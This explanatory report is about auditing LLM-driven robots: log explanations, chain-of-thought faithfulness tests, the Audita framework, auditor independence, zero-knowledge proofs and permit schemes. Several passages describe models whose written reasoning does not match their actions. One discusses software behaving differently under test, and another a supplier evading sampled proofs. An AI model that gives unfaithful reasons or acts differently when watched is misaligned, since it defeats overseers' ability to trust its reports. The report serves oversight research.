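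Some of the mistakes concerned things an auditor would want to know. On the third journey, an obstacle blocked the only door to the first destination, and the robot had to give up on that destination. The model sometimes missed that a trip which began normally was later cancelled. It also confused steps that failed with steps that later recovered. Even on the simplest journey, it correctly answered only slightly more than half of the questions about specific goals and locations.

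Seventeen people also rated 48 of the answers, mostly favourably. Their ratings varied more for some inaccurate or irrelevant answers, so a reader's satisfaction is a poor test of accuracy. The researchers used Cronbach's alpha to check whether their five rating questions gave consistent results. They cite the value of 0.98 as a sign of strong agreement, but it doesn't show that the raters agreed with each other or that the answers were true.

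A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but an auditor should still use such answers only to find the relevant log entries, and then read those entries directly. This robot's log also contained the events that made its conventional software change course, such as an obstacle in its path. If a language model had planned the route, the log would contain the model's stated reason, and the explanation might just repeat that reason.

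### Does the written reasoning drive the action?

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from reasoning that is merely functional, meaning that it improves performance. They cite Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), who found unfaithful reasoning in language models even when the prompts were not designed to provoke it.

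One way researchers have tested robot models is by interrupting their reasoning. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a test that makes a model act after only some of its reasoning steps, then measures how far the action differs from the one it chooses after all of them. A large difference suggests that the missing steps mattered. The difference was notably small when the model had written no reasoning, so it could apparently choose much the same action without any. The paper suggests that this was because the model's developers had built it from an earlier model that acted without reasoning.

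A second test is to replace a model's written reasoning and check whether its actions change. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this by correcting mistakes in the reasoning of two models. In one example, the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 was turning left and had a yellow arrow, but wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight on was green. With corrected reasoning, it slowed to a stop, and the average error of its best predicted path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. The robot-arm model DeepThinkVLA wrote that it was already holding a box of cream cheese when it was not, and correcting this hardly changed its movement.

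The same contrast appeared in larger simulated tests, in which the researchers steered each model towards correct reasoning as it wrote. The driving model's share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and its collisions in difficult scenes fell by 30.4%. For the arm, the accuracy of statements about what it was holding rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate across 1,509 attempts stayed about the same. Karnik and colleagues also cite *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, which found that DeepThinkVLA's actions depended on the objects named in its reasoning but not on the spatial terms. If the care home's robot used a model like that, the words "left cup" in its reasoning would be weak evidence of why it reached left.

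Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 road images and checked whether both a model's reasoning and its planned path responded. In one case, a model wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning and path both responded properly in only 4.6% of cases. A model that the researchers had trained to reason more consistently reached 7.6%. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes rather than three. None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images like these, so the low scores probably exaggerate how badly they would do on real roads.

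Their theoretical argument is more useful to an auditor. They divide a decision into a description of the scene, a justification, a chosen manoeuvre and a path, and check whether these agree with each other and with the camera image. Faithful reasoning must pass this check, but unfaithful reasoning can pass it too, because the model may compute its path in some other way and still write a plausible justification. An auditor can therefore treat an inconsistency as evidence against a stated reason, but can't conclude that the reason is true just because everything is consistent.

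Even a plan that drives the robot's actions may fail. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a gap between what a robot model plans in words and what its movements physically achieve. For example, a robot might plan to take the correct cup but knock it over.

### What a stated reason is worth

An auditor can use the robot's stated reason to decide which causes to test first, but can't clear the robot or its maker without other evidence. If the planner wrote that the cup had Mrs Ellis's name on it, the auditor should compare this with the image. A mismatch is good evidence of a fault, whether or not the false statement caused the robot to choose that cup.

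The auditor can also test the stated reason by replaying the request with the sentence changed to "The nearer cup belongs to another resident." If the planner still chooses the nearer cup in nearly every run, the original sentence probably had little effect on its choice. If it switches to the other cup, the auditor can give the stated reason more weight, but only for that model and that kind of decision.

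Text that other software uses is stronger evidence of why a robot acted than text that nothing else reads. When the planner outputs "fetch the nearer cup" and the arm software acts on it, those words help cause the delivery. A reason the robot gives later, when the nurse asks why it brought that cup, is weaker evidence than either kind of text because it came too late to influence the delivery.

### When several agents share the cause

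Changing one element at a time misses some causes. Suppose the label-reading software wrongly identifies the left cup as Mrs Ellis's, a memory entry contains the same error, and either error is enough to make the planner choose that cup. If only one were corrected, the robot would still bring the wrong cup, so neither error would appear to be a cause. Du and Chen designed Audita for such cases, in which several programs, machines or people contribute to one outcome.

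In Audita, each participant signs its messages. A message states which earlier messages it responds to and what effect it should have. After an adverse outcome, the system first discards any command whose effect never reached that outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of messages that would have prevented the outcome if they had been different, and gives it the grade

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

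Here |X| is the number of messages in that set, and |W| is the number of other messages that the calculation has to keep unchanged. In the example, both the label report and the memory entry have to change and no other message has to be kept unchanged, so each gets 1/2. The care worker's order gets 1, because there would have been no delivery without it. The grades are not shares of blame and need not add up to one.

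Audita assesses fault separately, so a participant with a high grade may not be at fault. It checks what duties each participant had and whether it broke them, and finds a participant culpable only if it both broke a duty and contributed to the outcome. The care worker would be a cause of the near miss but not culpable. A participant can also be culpable for failing to act, for example if the planner had a duty to check the label and never did.

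Someone must write those duties down beforehand, and the verdict depends heavily on them. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, 69.8% of the culpability findings changed.

The system's guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- The auditor can rerun the software exactly. Otherwise, the results are only statistical.
- All influence between participants passes through the record. If the care worker pointed at the trolley, Audita would miss it.
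- Nobody has stolen a signing key, although people with valid keys may behave as badly as they like.

Under these assumptions, Du and Chen prove that Audita never finds a participant culpable if its recorded conduct met its duties, even if someone tries to frame that participant. For example, a saboteur could program the arm to take the wrong cup only when a particular care worker gives the order. Her order would be a real cause of the mistake, but she would have broken no duty. In 600 simulated attacks of this general kind, Audita never found the victim culpable and always identified the attacker. Du and Chen also prove that deleting evidence can't produce a clean acquittal, because the system reports what evidence is missing and who wrote it.

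Another of their proofs shows that no standard based only on the record can clear everyone who met their duties and also catch every harmful mistake. For example, if software follows all its duties but misreads a smudged label, an auditor who checks its conduct will clear it. To catch the error, the auditor would need to know what the label really said.

The experiments give some support for the approach. Du and Chen tested it on language models that worked together on school-level maths problems, and its error in assigning responsibility was 0.16 to 0.17, compared with 0.59 for a language model asked to name the culprit. Audita made no errors in simulated robot accidents, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the correct answers came from the same theory of responsibility. Stronger evidence comes from 300 simulated accidents in which nobody was at fault. Audita blamed no one,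 while the language-model judges always named a culprit, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none". Auditors should therefore be wary of asking a chatbot to decide from a log who was to blame.

Audita's advantage disappears when the auditor can't rerun the events. On 184 fixed logs from an existing benchmark, a reduced version identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the language-model judges. The time needed for the full calculation also roughly doubles with each additional possible cause. Eight causes take about a second, so 20 would take just over an hour and 30 about seven weeks.

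Du and Chen have not tested Audita on physical robots. Audita works only when the adverse outcome occurs at a definite moment, so it can't deal with harm that builds up gradually, such as dehydration in a resident whose robot leaves her water slightly out of reach every day.

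## Who audits, and what they are allowed to see

Du and Chen's method requires someone to write down each participant's duties, collect the records and rerun the software. The robot's maker, the care home and the language model's supplier could all lose money or reputation over the result, so it matters which of them controls the auditor and what the auditor is allowed to see.

### The parts of independence

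Suppose the maker hires an auditing firm after the wrong-cup incident. The maker chooses the firm, pays its fee, sets the criteria by telling it to use the maker's own test manual, and decides whether anyone else may read the report. Control over these four things determines whether an audit is independent, so this one is not, even if the firm's staff are honest and own no shares in the maker.

A robot maker that chooses its auditor can avoid strict ones, and one that pays its auditor can promise more work next year to encourage a favorable result. If the maker also sets the criteria, even a strict and honest auditor may pass a dangerous robot, because the criteria might cover only whether the robot drops cups.

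Control over which reports are published is easier to overlook. Suppose the robot has a serious fault, and each competent auditor has a 20% chance of missing it, independently of the others. A maker that commissions three audits has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488). It can then publish only that report, even if every auditor was honest.

Different parties can hold these powers. For example, the care home could choose the firm, the maker could pay it, and a regulator could set the criteria and publish the report.

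An internal audit lacks this independence because the company controls the whole audit. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", which makes a product look safe without making it safer.

*Governing AI safety through independent audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposes that outsiders audit highly automated systems. The audits would cover risk assessments before use, audit trails during operation, and whether the system follows the rules of the place where it works. For the care-home robot, the auditor would check whether anyone had considered beforehand that a resident might get the wrong drink, whether the log shows what the planner received, and whether the robot followed local rules on care. An internal team could examine the same three things, so the proposal's main addition is the auditor's independence.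 Falco's colleagues on the paper include a former chairman of the American transport accident investigator, staff of the insurer Swiss Re, and Marina Jirotka, who co-proposed the ethical black box.

### Levels of access

An independent auditor who can't see the evidence may learn less than an employee who can. Auditors can have five main kinds of access, and each lets them answer different questions about the wrong cup.

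| Access | What the auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observation | How often the robot brings the wrong cup in staged deliveries | Whether the planner or the arm is at fault |
| Queries to the model | Which cup the planner chooses when the auditor writes the request | What the robot's own software sent that afternoon |
| Logs | What the planner received and chose that afternoon | Whether it usually makes that choice |
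| Weights and training data | Whether the model is the approved version, and what examples it learned from | How the robot behaves among real trolleys and residents |
| Staff | Why nobody wrote a rule about labels, and whether anyone had reported the problem before | Whether people remember correctly and speak freely |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine its output. An auditor who has a copy of the weights can run the model privately. One who sends queries to the supplier's server has to trust that the supplier treats auditors like any other customer. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite as a warning the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which the cars' software behaved differently during official tests than on the road. An auditor can reduce this risk by using an ordinary customer account and not announcing the test.

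More technical access isn't always more useful. An auditor with the weights but no logs could study the model for months and never learn that the care home had entered the resident's care plan under the wrong name. To find out why the robot delivered the wrong cup, an auditor would probably learn more from the logs and a day of staged deliveries than from the training data.

In practice, auditors of AI systems get much less access than the table lists. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, they typically have only the public interface that any customer uses, and developers rarely let them examine training data or code. They also tend to study models apart from the products that use them. A summary of the report *Frontier AI auditing* likewise describes most assessments as relying on public information or on limited access that developers control by contract.

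Other industries give their auditors more access. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a shared international audit programme for medical devices that gives authorities full access to the systems they audit. Makers of medical devices have trade secrets too, so secrecy alone is a weak reason for denying such access to auditors of robots.

### When the maker rents the model

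A robot maker that rents its language model can't give an auditor full access, even if it wants to, because the weights sit on the supplier's servers and the maker sees only what it sends to the model and what comes back. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that each party in such a supply chain can generally see and control only the components it manages.

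In the wrong-cup case, the care home knows its staff, its trolleys and the care plans. The maker knows the system prompt, the arm software and the logs, while the supplier knows the weights, the training data and any filters it applies to requests. An auditor hired by the care home can demand the care home's information but needs the maker and the supplier to cooperate for the rest, and the supplier may have no contract with the care home.

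The fault may also lie in how the components are combined. Neumann and Singh give the example of an employee who tells a workplace chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a rented service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a response. The employer ends up with a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. An audit of any single component might find nothing wrong.

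A robot could fail in the same way. Suppose the label reader returns "Ellis, 60% confident", the maker's software drops the percentage to save space, and the planner treats the name as certain. The label reader's output was suitably cautious, and the planner's action was reasonable given its input. An auditor would find the fault only by following one label through all three programs.

The maker can show an auditor a downloadable model, which solves part of this problem, but Neumann and Singh note that the software around the model can remain hidden. They also expect AI agents to make audits harder, since an agent may choose its tools while it works, so the chain of components can differ from one request to the next. An auditor then needs a record of which tools ran for the delivery in question, which a diagram of the robot's design won't provide.

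The supplier can also cut off access to the model. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial company that lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Belo could appeal only through an online form. A robot maker in that position would lose its planner, and its auditor would lose the model under investigation. The maker's contract can require the supplier to keep old versions, give notice of changes and let auditors question its staff, but a small robotics company may not have the bargaining power to get those terms.

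### What researchers mean by auditing a whole system

Aviation has had audits of how components work together since the 1960s. Davis and colleagues searched for the equivalent in AI. They screened 4,259 documents from searches that ended in November 2024 and kept the 58 that proposed, carried out or reviewed an audit of something larger than a model. Only four of the 58 (6.9%) dealt with robots.

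They compared the 58 with three conditions that aviation audits meet: the auditor is external and independent, the process follows a standard, and the tests take place at the level where the fault would occur. The last condition means that an auditor who suspects that the label reader and planner misinterpret each other's output has to test them together.

The researchers had selected the documents for meeting this condition, but most failed the other two. Nearly 75% described internal audits, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Fewer than half used the word "auditor" for anyone involved. System developers took part in 46.6% of the audits, and outside vendors, such as component suppliers, took part in about a quarter. Davis and colleagues conclude that the work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

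These are shares of published documents, and about two-thirds of the documents propose a method without applying an existing one, so the figures don't measure how often companies hire outside auditors. They suggest that someone who wants to audit an LLM-driven robot as a whole will find few tested procedures to copy.

In some documents, researchers also claimed to have audited more than they measured. In one, they said they had audited systems for detecting skin cancer, but they had measured only the models. Auditors would do the same with a robot if they tested its planner on written questions about drinks and then certified its deliveries.

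### Proof without disclosure

Scaramuzza and colleagues offer a technical answer to suppliers who refuse access because their models are trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their framework, the statement concerns a computation:

$$C(x, w) = y$$

Here C is the computation, x is the input that both sides can see, w is the secret and y is the visible output. In the wrong-cup example, x would be the logged request, including the image and the random seed, w the model's weights, and y the plan to fetch the nearer cup.

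The supplier first publishes a fingerprint of the approved model, which commits it to those weights without disclosing them. After the incident, the supplier rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for steps that don't fit that form. It then generates a proof that weights with the published fingerprint turn this request into this plan. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the supplier had secretly switched to a cheaper model, it could produce a valid proof only if the approved model would have given the same plan.

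A valid proof establishes which model produced the plan. Without it, a supplier could claim that any model had. The proof doesn't show whether the plan was safe, whether the image showed the real trolley, or why the model chose the nearer cup.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their framework on models for tabular data and on MobileNet-v2, a small image-recognition model, all far simpler than a robot's planner. They conclude that full proofs suit audits on demand, where an auditor asks about particular decisions. For a continuous stream of requests, they describe methods that reduce computation by proving only a random sample.

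Sampling works well against a supplier that cheats often. If the supplier provides proofs for a random 1% of all requests and used the wrong model for 100 requests in total, the auditor has a 63% chance of catching at least one. If it used the wrong model for only ten, the chance falls to about 10%. A supplier that switched models only in rare, difficult cases could easily escape notice, so the auditor should also request full proofs for every incident.

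A simpler arrangement is to let the auditor examine the model on the supplier's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could then run new tests as well as confirm old outputs, and a regulator with legal powers could require the supplier to allow this. Proofs are most useful where nobody has such powers, or where the auditor also works for the supplier's competitors.

### Waymo's outside reviews

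TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, has reviewed three of Waymo's safety programmes. These reviews illustrate what a company can buy from an outside auditor and what the public then learns.

In 2024 TÜV SÜD reviewed how Waymo works with police, fire and ambulance crews. Waymo reports that its programme met AVSC-I-01-2024, a set of guidelines from an industry consortium on automated vehicles. TÜV SÜD also took part in closed-course tests, including tests of whether the car recognised an officer's instructions and could handle an active accident scene.

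The 2025 audits covered two other programmes, including remote assistance, in which a car in an unusual situation asks a person for information but keeps control of the driving. According to Waymo, TÜV SÜD examined the staff's training and practices, visited the site for several days, and confirmed that the programme followed the same consortium's best practice.

The other was the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. TÜV SÜD read Waymo's policies on how staff write claims, find evidence for them and manage the process. It interviewed several team members to check that they followed the policies. Waymo says the programme met all of the consortium's guidance on assessing safety cases, as well as ISO 15026-2, an international standard for such arguments.

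An audit of a programme checks whether a company has a sound procedure and follows it, while an audit of driving examines what the cars do. A company could have an excellent procedure for collecting evidence and still misjudge how its cars respond to a flooded road, just as a care home could have a thorough policy on drinks but a robot that can't read labels. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that TÜV SÜD checked whether the safety case reached the right conclusion. The closed-course tests came closest to an audit of driving, but they covered only a few situations. The crash rates are much better evidence of how the cars perform on public roads.

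A programme audit is still useful because, unlike crash rates, it can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. If Waymo's staff had been ignoring evidence that didn't suit them, interviews and documents might have revealed it. This is a known danger of safety cases, and Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, acknowledge that people may build them afterwards to highlight the favourable parts. Waymo published the paper partly to ease that concern, but it explains how the company constructs its argument without giving the argument itself. The paper describes itself as "a methods paper, not a results paper".

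The reviews meet the four parts of independence moderately well. Waymo presumably chose and paid TÜV SÜD, though its announcements don't mention the fee. The criteria came from outside the company, but Waymo's head of safety best practices, Francesca Favarò, says in one announcement that the company "has spent years informing industry best practices". That involvement is reasonable when few others have the experience, but it makes the criteria less likely to require anything Waymo doesn't already do.

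Waymo announced the results on its blog. The posts name the standards and quote a TÜV SÜD director, but they don't list any faults or recommendations, or give the number of interviews. A reader can't tell whether TÜV SÜD found nothing to correct or found problems that Waymo fixed before the announcement. Finding problems would be more reassuring, because it would show that the auditor had looked hard for them.

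Even so, Waymo did more than it had once proposed that the law should require. According to Favarò and colleagues, it proposed to the US government in 2021 that makers should begin by certifying their own safety cases.

### A safety chief's lawsuit against Figure AI

Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, kept its safety work in-house. *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*, published by heise online, reports that the company was setting up a centre to test, among other things, how stable its robots are and whether they recognise people and animals. Robert Gruendel, the company's head of product safety, wrote about the plans.

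Figure AI dismissed him in September 2025. On 21 November he sued the company in a federal court in California, claiming that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Gruendel's complaint makes several allegations that an auditor would want to check. According to the law firm DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), it alleges that impact tests showed the F.02 robot could exert far more force than it takes to fracture an adult's skull, and that a robot struck a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. It also alleges that the company had no formal system for reporting incidents and near misses, and that it removed a safety feature for appearance without the safety team's approval. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*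 reports that Gruendel says the company "gutted" a safety plan after he had presented it to prospective investors.

Figure AI says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and calls his allegations falsehoods that it will discredit in court. Gruendel says the company told him at the time that the reason was a change of direction. No ruling on his claims appears to be public, so they are not yet evidence that the company's robots are dangerous.

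Whoever is right, the case shows a limit of internal audits. Gruendel had access that outside auditors rarely get, including test data and meetings with the chief executive, but his employer could end it by dismissing him. California law offers some protection by presuming retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, a presumption the employer must then rebut. That may help a dismissed employee get compensation, but it doesn't ensure that anyone resumes checking the robots.

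An outside auditor with access to records could have tested several of the allegations within days, by checking whether Figure AI had a register of near misses and what forces the impact tests measured. If the allegations are false, such an audit would also have given the company a better defence than its own denial.

### Do paid auditors find fault?

Critics of paid audits argue that a firm which depends on its clients for future work will avoid upsetting them, and that its certificates would therefore reassure buyers without informing them. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* makes the related argument that industry-led audits and standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

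People cite two serious cases as evidence that outside auditors go easy on clients who pay them, but neither case shows this. *Frontier AI auditing* treats the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about self-certification and commercial influence. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Davis and colleagues cite analyses that found inadequate review of the control software. But self-certification means that a maker approves its own work, so the case counts most heavily against internal audits. In the other case, Volkswagen deceived its testers, which is a reason to test without warning and to examine the software.

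Waymo has announced three successful reviews, but these don't settle the matter either. Its programmes may be good, the auditor may be lenient, or companies may announce only the reviews they pass. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how often the same auditor fails its clients.

One way to weaken the incentive is accreditation, in which an official body checks that auditors are competent and can withdraw its approval. In *Beyond the Hype*, Agility Robotics reports that its humanoid robot Digit passed a field inspection, carried out at a customer's warehouse by a laboratory that the American workplace-safety regulator recognises. Such a laboratory has more to lose from a careless approval than an unknown firm does. But accreditation covers only particular standards, and a laboratory expert in machine safety may know little about how a language model handles an ambiguous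 order.

Random assignment deals more directly with the incentive. A regulator or industry fund collects fees from all makers and draws an auditor for each from a list, so a lenient firm gets no more work than a strict one. But the list has to be long enough for the draw to matter, and very few firms are likely to have experts in both robotics and language models. A public body could also conduct the audits itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues draw on nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out how governments should divide audits of advanced AI between public and private auditors.

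Liability makes auditors pay for careless work. Suppose an auditor can gain £50,000 in future fees by overlooking a fault, with a 10% chance of being caught later. Leaving aside the auditor's reputation, the penalty has to exceed £500,000 before the auditor can expect to lose money by overlooking the fault. A regulator that rechecks a random sample of audits can raise the chance of discovery, so a smaller penalty is enough. However, liability may also lead a nervous auditor to write a report so full of qualifications that a care home can't use it.

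Requiring publication is cheaper than any of these. If makers had to register every audit before it began and publish the whole report afterwards, they could no longer commission three audits and publish only one. Readers could also see what the auditor had examined, and would notice if a review of paperwork was presented as a test of the robot. Some makers might then avoid voluntary audits altogether, so the rule works best where audits are compulsory or customers insist on them.

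The Decoder reports that business customers and insurers could push AI companies towards audits even without a legal requirement. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of AI and helps to develop standards for them but doesn't carry them out. The institute has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, so it will face questions about its own independence.

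An insurer is in some ways a better choice than the robot's maker to pay for an audit, because the insurer loses money when the auditor misses a dangerous fault. But it has little reason to pay for finding faults that never lead to a claim, so a robot that ignores residents with quiet voices or always serves the same person last could pass the insurer's audit every year.

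## Audit schemes proposed for robots

Three recent proposals differ on what an auditor should examine and when the auditor should return. One turns legal duties into audit criteria for a hospital cleaning robot. Another would give each robot a separate permit for each kind of task at each site, and the third would require a certificate before a robot goes into public use.

### A robot that cleans hospital ducts

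Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026), in *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, designed an audit framework and tried it on robots that clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals. These robots learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, which converts sensor readings into movements. The policy poses the same problem for an auditor as a vision-language-action model, although it isn't a language model, because nobody wrote its rules and they are hard to read from its numbers.

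The framework by Lucaj and colleagues turns obligations from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, into criteria that an auditor can check throughout the robot's life. These obligations include risk management, human oversight and post-market monitoring (tracking how a product performs after its sale). The framework also had to deal with responsibility shared by several parties, and with machinery law and sector rules that apply to the same robot.

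*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a method for turning the Act's obligations into checks. The method covers AI systems in general, and the paper illustrates it with one from the car industry. It sorts the obligations into 11 requirements, divides these into smaller parts and attaches checks to each part. A check is either a control, which concerns procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test, which measures what the system does. The last column of this table shows some of these checks applied to a duct-cleaning robot.

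| Duty | Check | Possible criterion for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A person can take control at any time | Staff can stop the robot halfway along a duct |
| Human oversight | Tamper-evident logs record actions and decisions | The log shows what the robot detected before it turned back |
| Robustness | The system has faced extreme loads or rare cases | The robot backs out of a partly collapsed duct |
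| Robustness | Someone monitors changes in the incoming data | Staff get an alert when readings no longer resemble the training data |
| Robustness | A person takes over after a failure | A stuck robot calls a technician instead of pushing harder |
| Accuracy | Confidence matches performance | Of the ducts it rates 95% likely to be clean, about 95% are clean |

Buscemi and colleagues class the check that a person can take control of the robot as a "control", so an auditor might approve it after reading the operating procedure. If the robot works in a metal duct, someone also has to send it in and press the stop button, because the duct may block the radio signal that carries the stop command.

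Lucaj and colleagues found that auditing helped with compliance and improved the system when it began early. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), an earlier trial, also suggests that starting early helps. Its auditors examined the vision software of GARMI, a research robot for the care of older people. The project team had produced a thorough ethical analysis of the robot's design, but kept too few records of its data and models to audit the whole robot. The auditors also asked the team to show that the software complied with data protection law, since it collects patients' facial expressions, gestures and posture. A team can change its record-keeping fairly easily while a robot is still in research, but if an accident happens later, the team can't recover records it never made. Both results come from very few projects, so they show that early auditing can help but not how much.

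Lucaj and colleagues' other main finding is that most audit methods are insufficient for robots like these. The methods were designed for software and for models that learn from labelled examples. They are insufficient because much of the evidence of a robot's compliance comes from simulation, and success in simulation doesn't guarantee safety in a real hospital.

### Why simulated runs are not enough

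Developers train and test robots in simulation because it is fast and nothing breaks. A duct-cleaning robot could complete a million simulated runs in less time than a thousand real ones. But the simulator contains only what its developers put into it, so robots can behave differently in the real world. Researchers call this difference the reality gap, or the sim-to-real gap.

Suppose the simulator reproduces most ducts well but leaves out wet dust and loose panels. Let q be the share of real runs that involve these missing conditions. If the robot fails at a rate p_s in the conditions the simulator covers and at a rate p_m in the missing ones, its real failure rate is

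$$p = (1-q)\,p_s + q\,p_m$$

By the 3/T rule, a million simulated runs without a failure put p_s below about three in a million. If 1% of real runs involve a condition the simulator lacks, and the robot fails in half of those, the real failure rate is about 0.5%, more than 1,600 times the limit from the simulation. Running the simulator for longer would not help, because it measures only p_s. To support a limit of 0.5%, the robot would need to complete about 600 runs in real ducts without a failure.

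Even this calculation favors the simulator, because it assumes that the simulated conditions are accurate. Real wheels grip a little differently from simulated ones, and real motors respond a little later. Reinforcement learning can make such errors matter more, because it rewards the policy for whatever works in the simulator, including movements that work only because the simulator is inaccurate.

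A digital twin, which is a simulation updated with measurements from the real system, can narrow the gap between simulation and reality. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) recommends twins for AI that controls buildings, but acknowledges that they don't close the gap completely. A twin of a ventilation system could show that a filter became blocked last week. A twin of a care home would be much harder to maintain, because cups, trolleys and residents move all day and few of them carry sensors.

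Real tests have limits too. Evidence that a system withstands one kind of change doesn't show that it withstands others, as Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. A robot that reads dry, flat labels perfectly may fail when a label is wet or curls around the cup.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, call for validating a robot's hardware, software and interaction with people under both simulated and real conditions. Simulation is good for finding failures that would be dangerous or slow to stage, and any failure found there deserves a follow-up. Real runs show how often the robot fails at work. In *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption*, an article about surgical robots, Sidley expects manufacturers to get more freedom to test high-risk AI in real conditions before sale, which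 may make such runs easier to arrange.

### One robot, one task, one site

Eide and Holt propose a much more detailed scheme, Autonomous Robotics Compliance (ARC). Its three layers are a model test, a certificate for the complete robot and a permit for the robot's work at one site. Their paper is a September 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It comes from Wybe Labs, the company that devised the certificate and the permit, and nobody has validated the scheme's thresholds.

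In the model test, an AI laboratory or a group of benchmark developers runs ASIMOV-Agentic on the exact version of the model that the robot will use. The scenarios have to suit the robot's surroundings and how closely it works with people. For a robot that works near care-home residents, Eide and Holt suggest that the model should violate safety limits in fewer than 15% of cases. The leading models of 2025 did much worse on ASIMOV-2.0, though that test was different and deliberately difficult.

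An independent, accredited body issues the certificate and assesses the whole robot on eight abilities, including planning, correcting its own mistakes and recognising when it shouldn't act. In an invented example, a meal-delivery robot has a weighted average of 857, with a score of 920 for keeping to its limits. But it scores 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the minimum of 750, so it gets a conditional result and has to work under closer supervision.

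This is sensible, because a high average can't hide a serious weakness. But Eide and Holt give no evidence for the figure of 750, and they acknowledge that they haven't finished specifying how to write the test scenarios, score them or check that different assessors agree. Until they do, one body might give a robot 720 and another 780.

The permit covers one identified robot doing one class of task at one site. It also classifies the work in four ways, some of which limit how independently the robot may act.

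| Classification | Levels | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A0 remote control, A1 assisted, A2 supervised, A3 conditional, A4 limited high autonomy, A5 unrestricted | No robot can qualify for A5 |
| Contact with people | C0 none, C1 nearby work and interaction, C2 physical assistance, C3 clinical or bodily procedures | At most A2 for C2, with live supervision, and A1 for C3 |
| Environment | E0 controlled industrial site, E1 certified institution, E2 private home | Evidence from one class doesn't count towards a higher one |
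| Learning | LM0 none, LM1 tested updates only, LM2 learning on site, LM3 learning shared across a fleet | At most A4 for LM0 and LM1, A3 for LM2, and usually A2 for LM3 |

A robot that fetches drinks in a care home would probably start with a provisional permit at A2, C1, E1 and LM1. To move up to A3, it would have to complete the 400 supervised hours with few interventions and have no unresolved near miss or injury. It would also have to handle at least 98% of unexpected problems by the prescribed procedure, which is to secure whatever it is holding, announce the problem, move to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. Getting out of trouble by luck counts against it. A robot that meets only ten such problems in 400 hours would have to handle all ten by the procedure, because one lapse would lower its rate to 90%. The rule allows a lapse only if the robot meets at least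 50 problems.

The strongest reason to tie permits to a site is that many faults depend on local arrangements. The wrong-cup incident could happen only with two residents' cups on one trolley, so a year of faultless deliveries in a home that uses a separate tray for each resident would not have revealed the problem. The drawback is that evidence from similar homes does not count toward the threshold. If 50 homes have each observed the robot for 400 hours, the fifty-first still has to start from zero, although a shorter trial focused on what differs there would probably be enough.

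The classes also miss some dangers. Contact levels measure how closely the robot works with someone's body, so handing a resident a drink is C1, even if the wrong drink could kill them. Helping someone put on a coat might be C2, which has much stricter limits. Classifying actions by the worst plausible result of a mistake as well would fill this gap.

The meal-delivery robot in Eide and Holt's example would also have trouble telling whose meal is whose. To protect residents' privacy, it relies on thermal and depth sensors, which can't normally read a printed name, and uses ordinary video only for a limited time to diagnose faults. It would need another way to identify each meal, such as an electronic tag on the tray.

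### Who issues and suspends the permit

Of the three layers, only the certificate clearly requires an outside assessor. The AI laboratory may test its own model. For the permit, the site's operator and a named responsible person assess the evidence, subject to any oversight that applies. The care home has probably already paid for the robot, which gives it a reason to grant the permit. Eide and Holt leave open who may issue, suspend and revoke these credentials.

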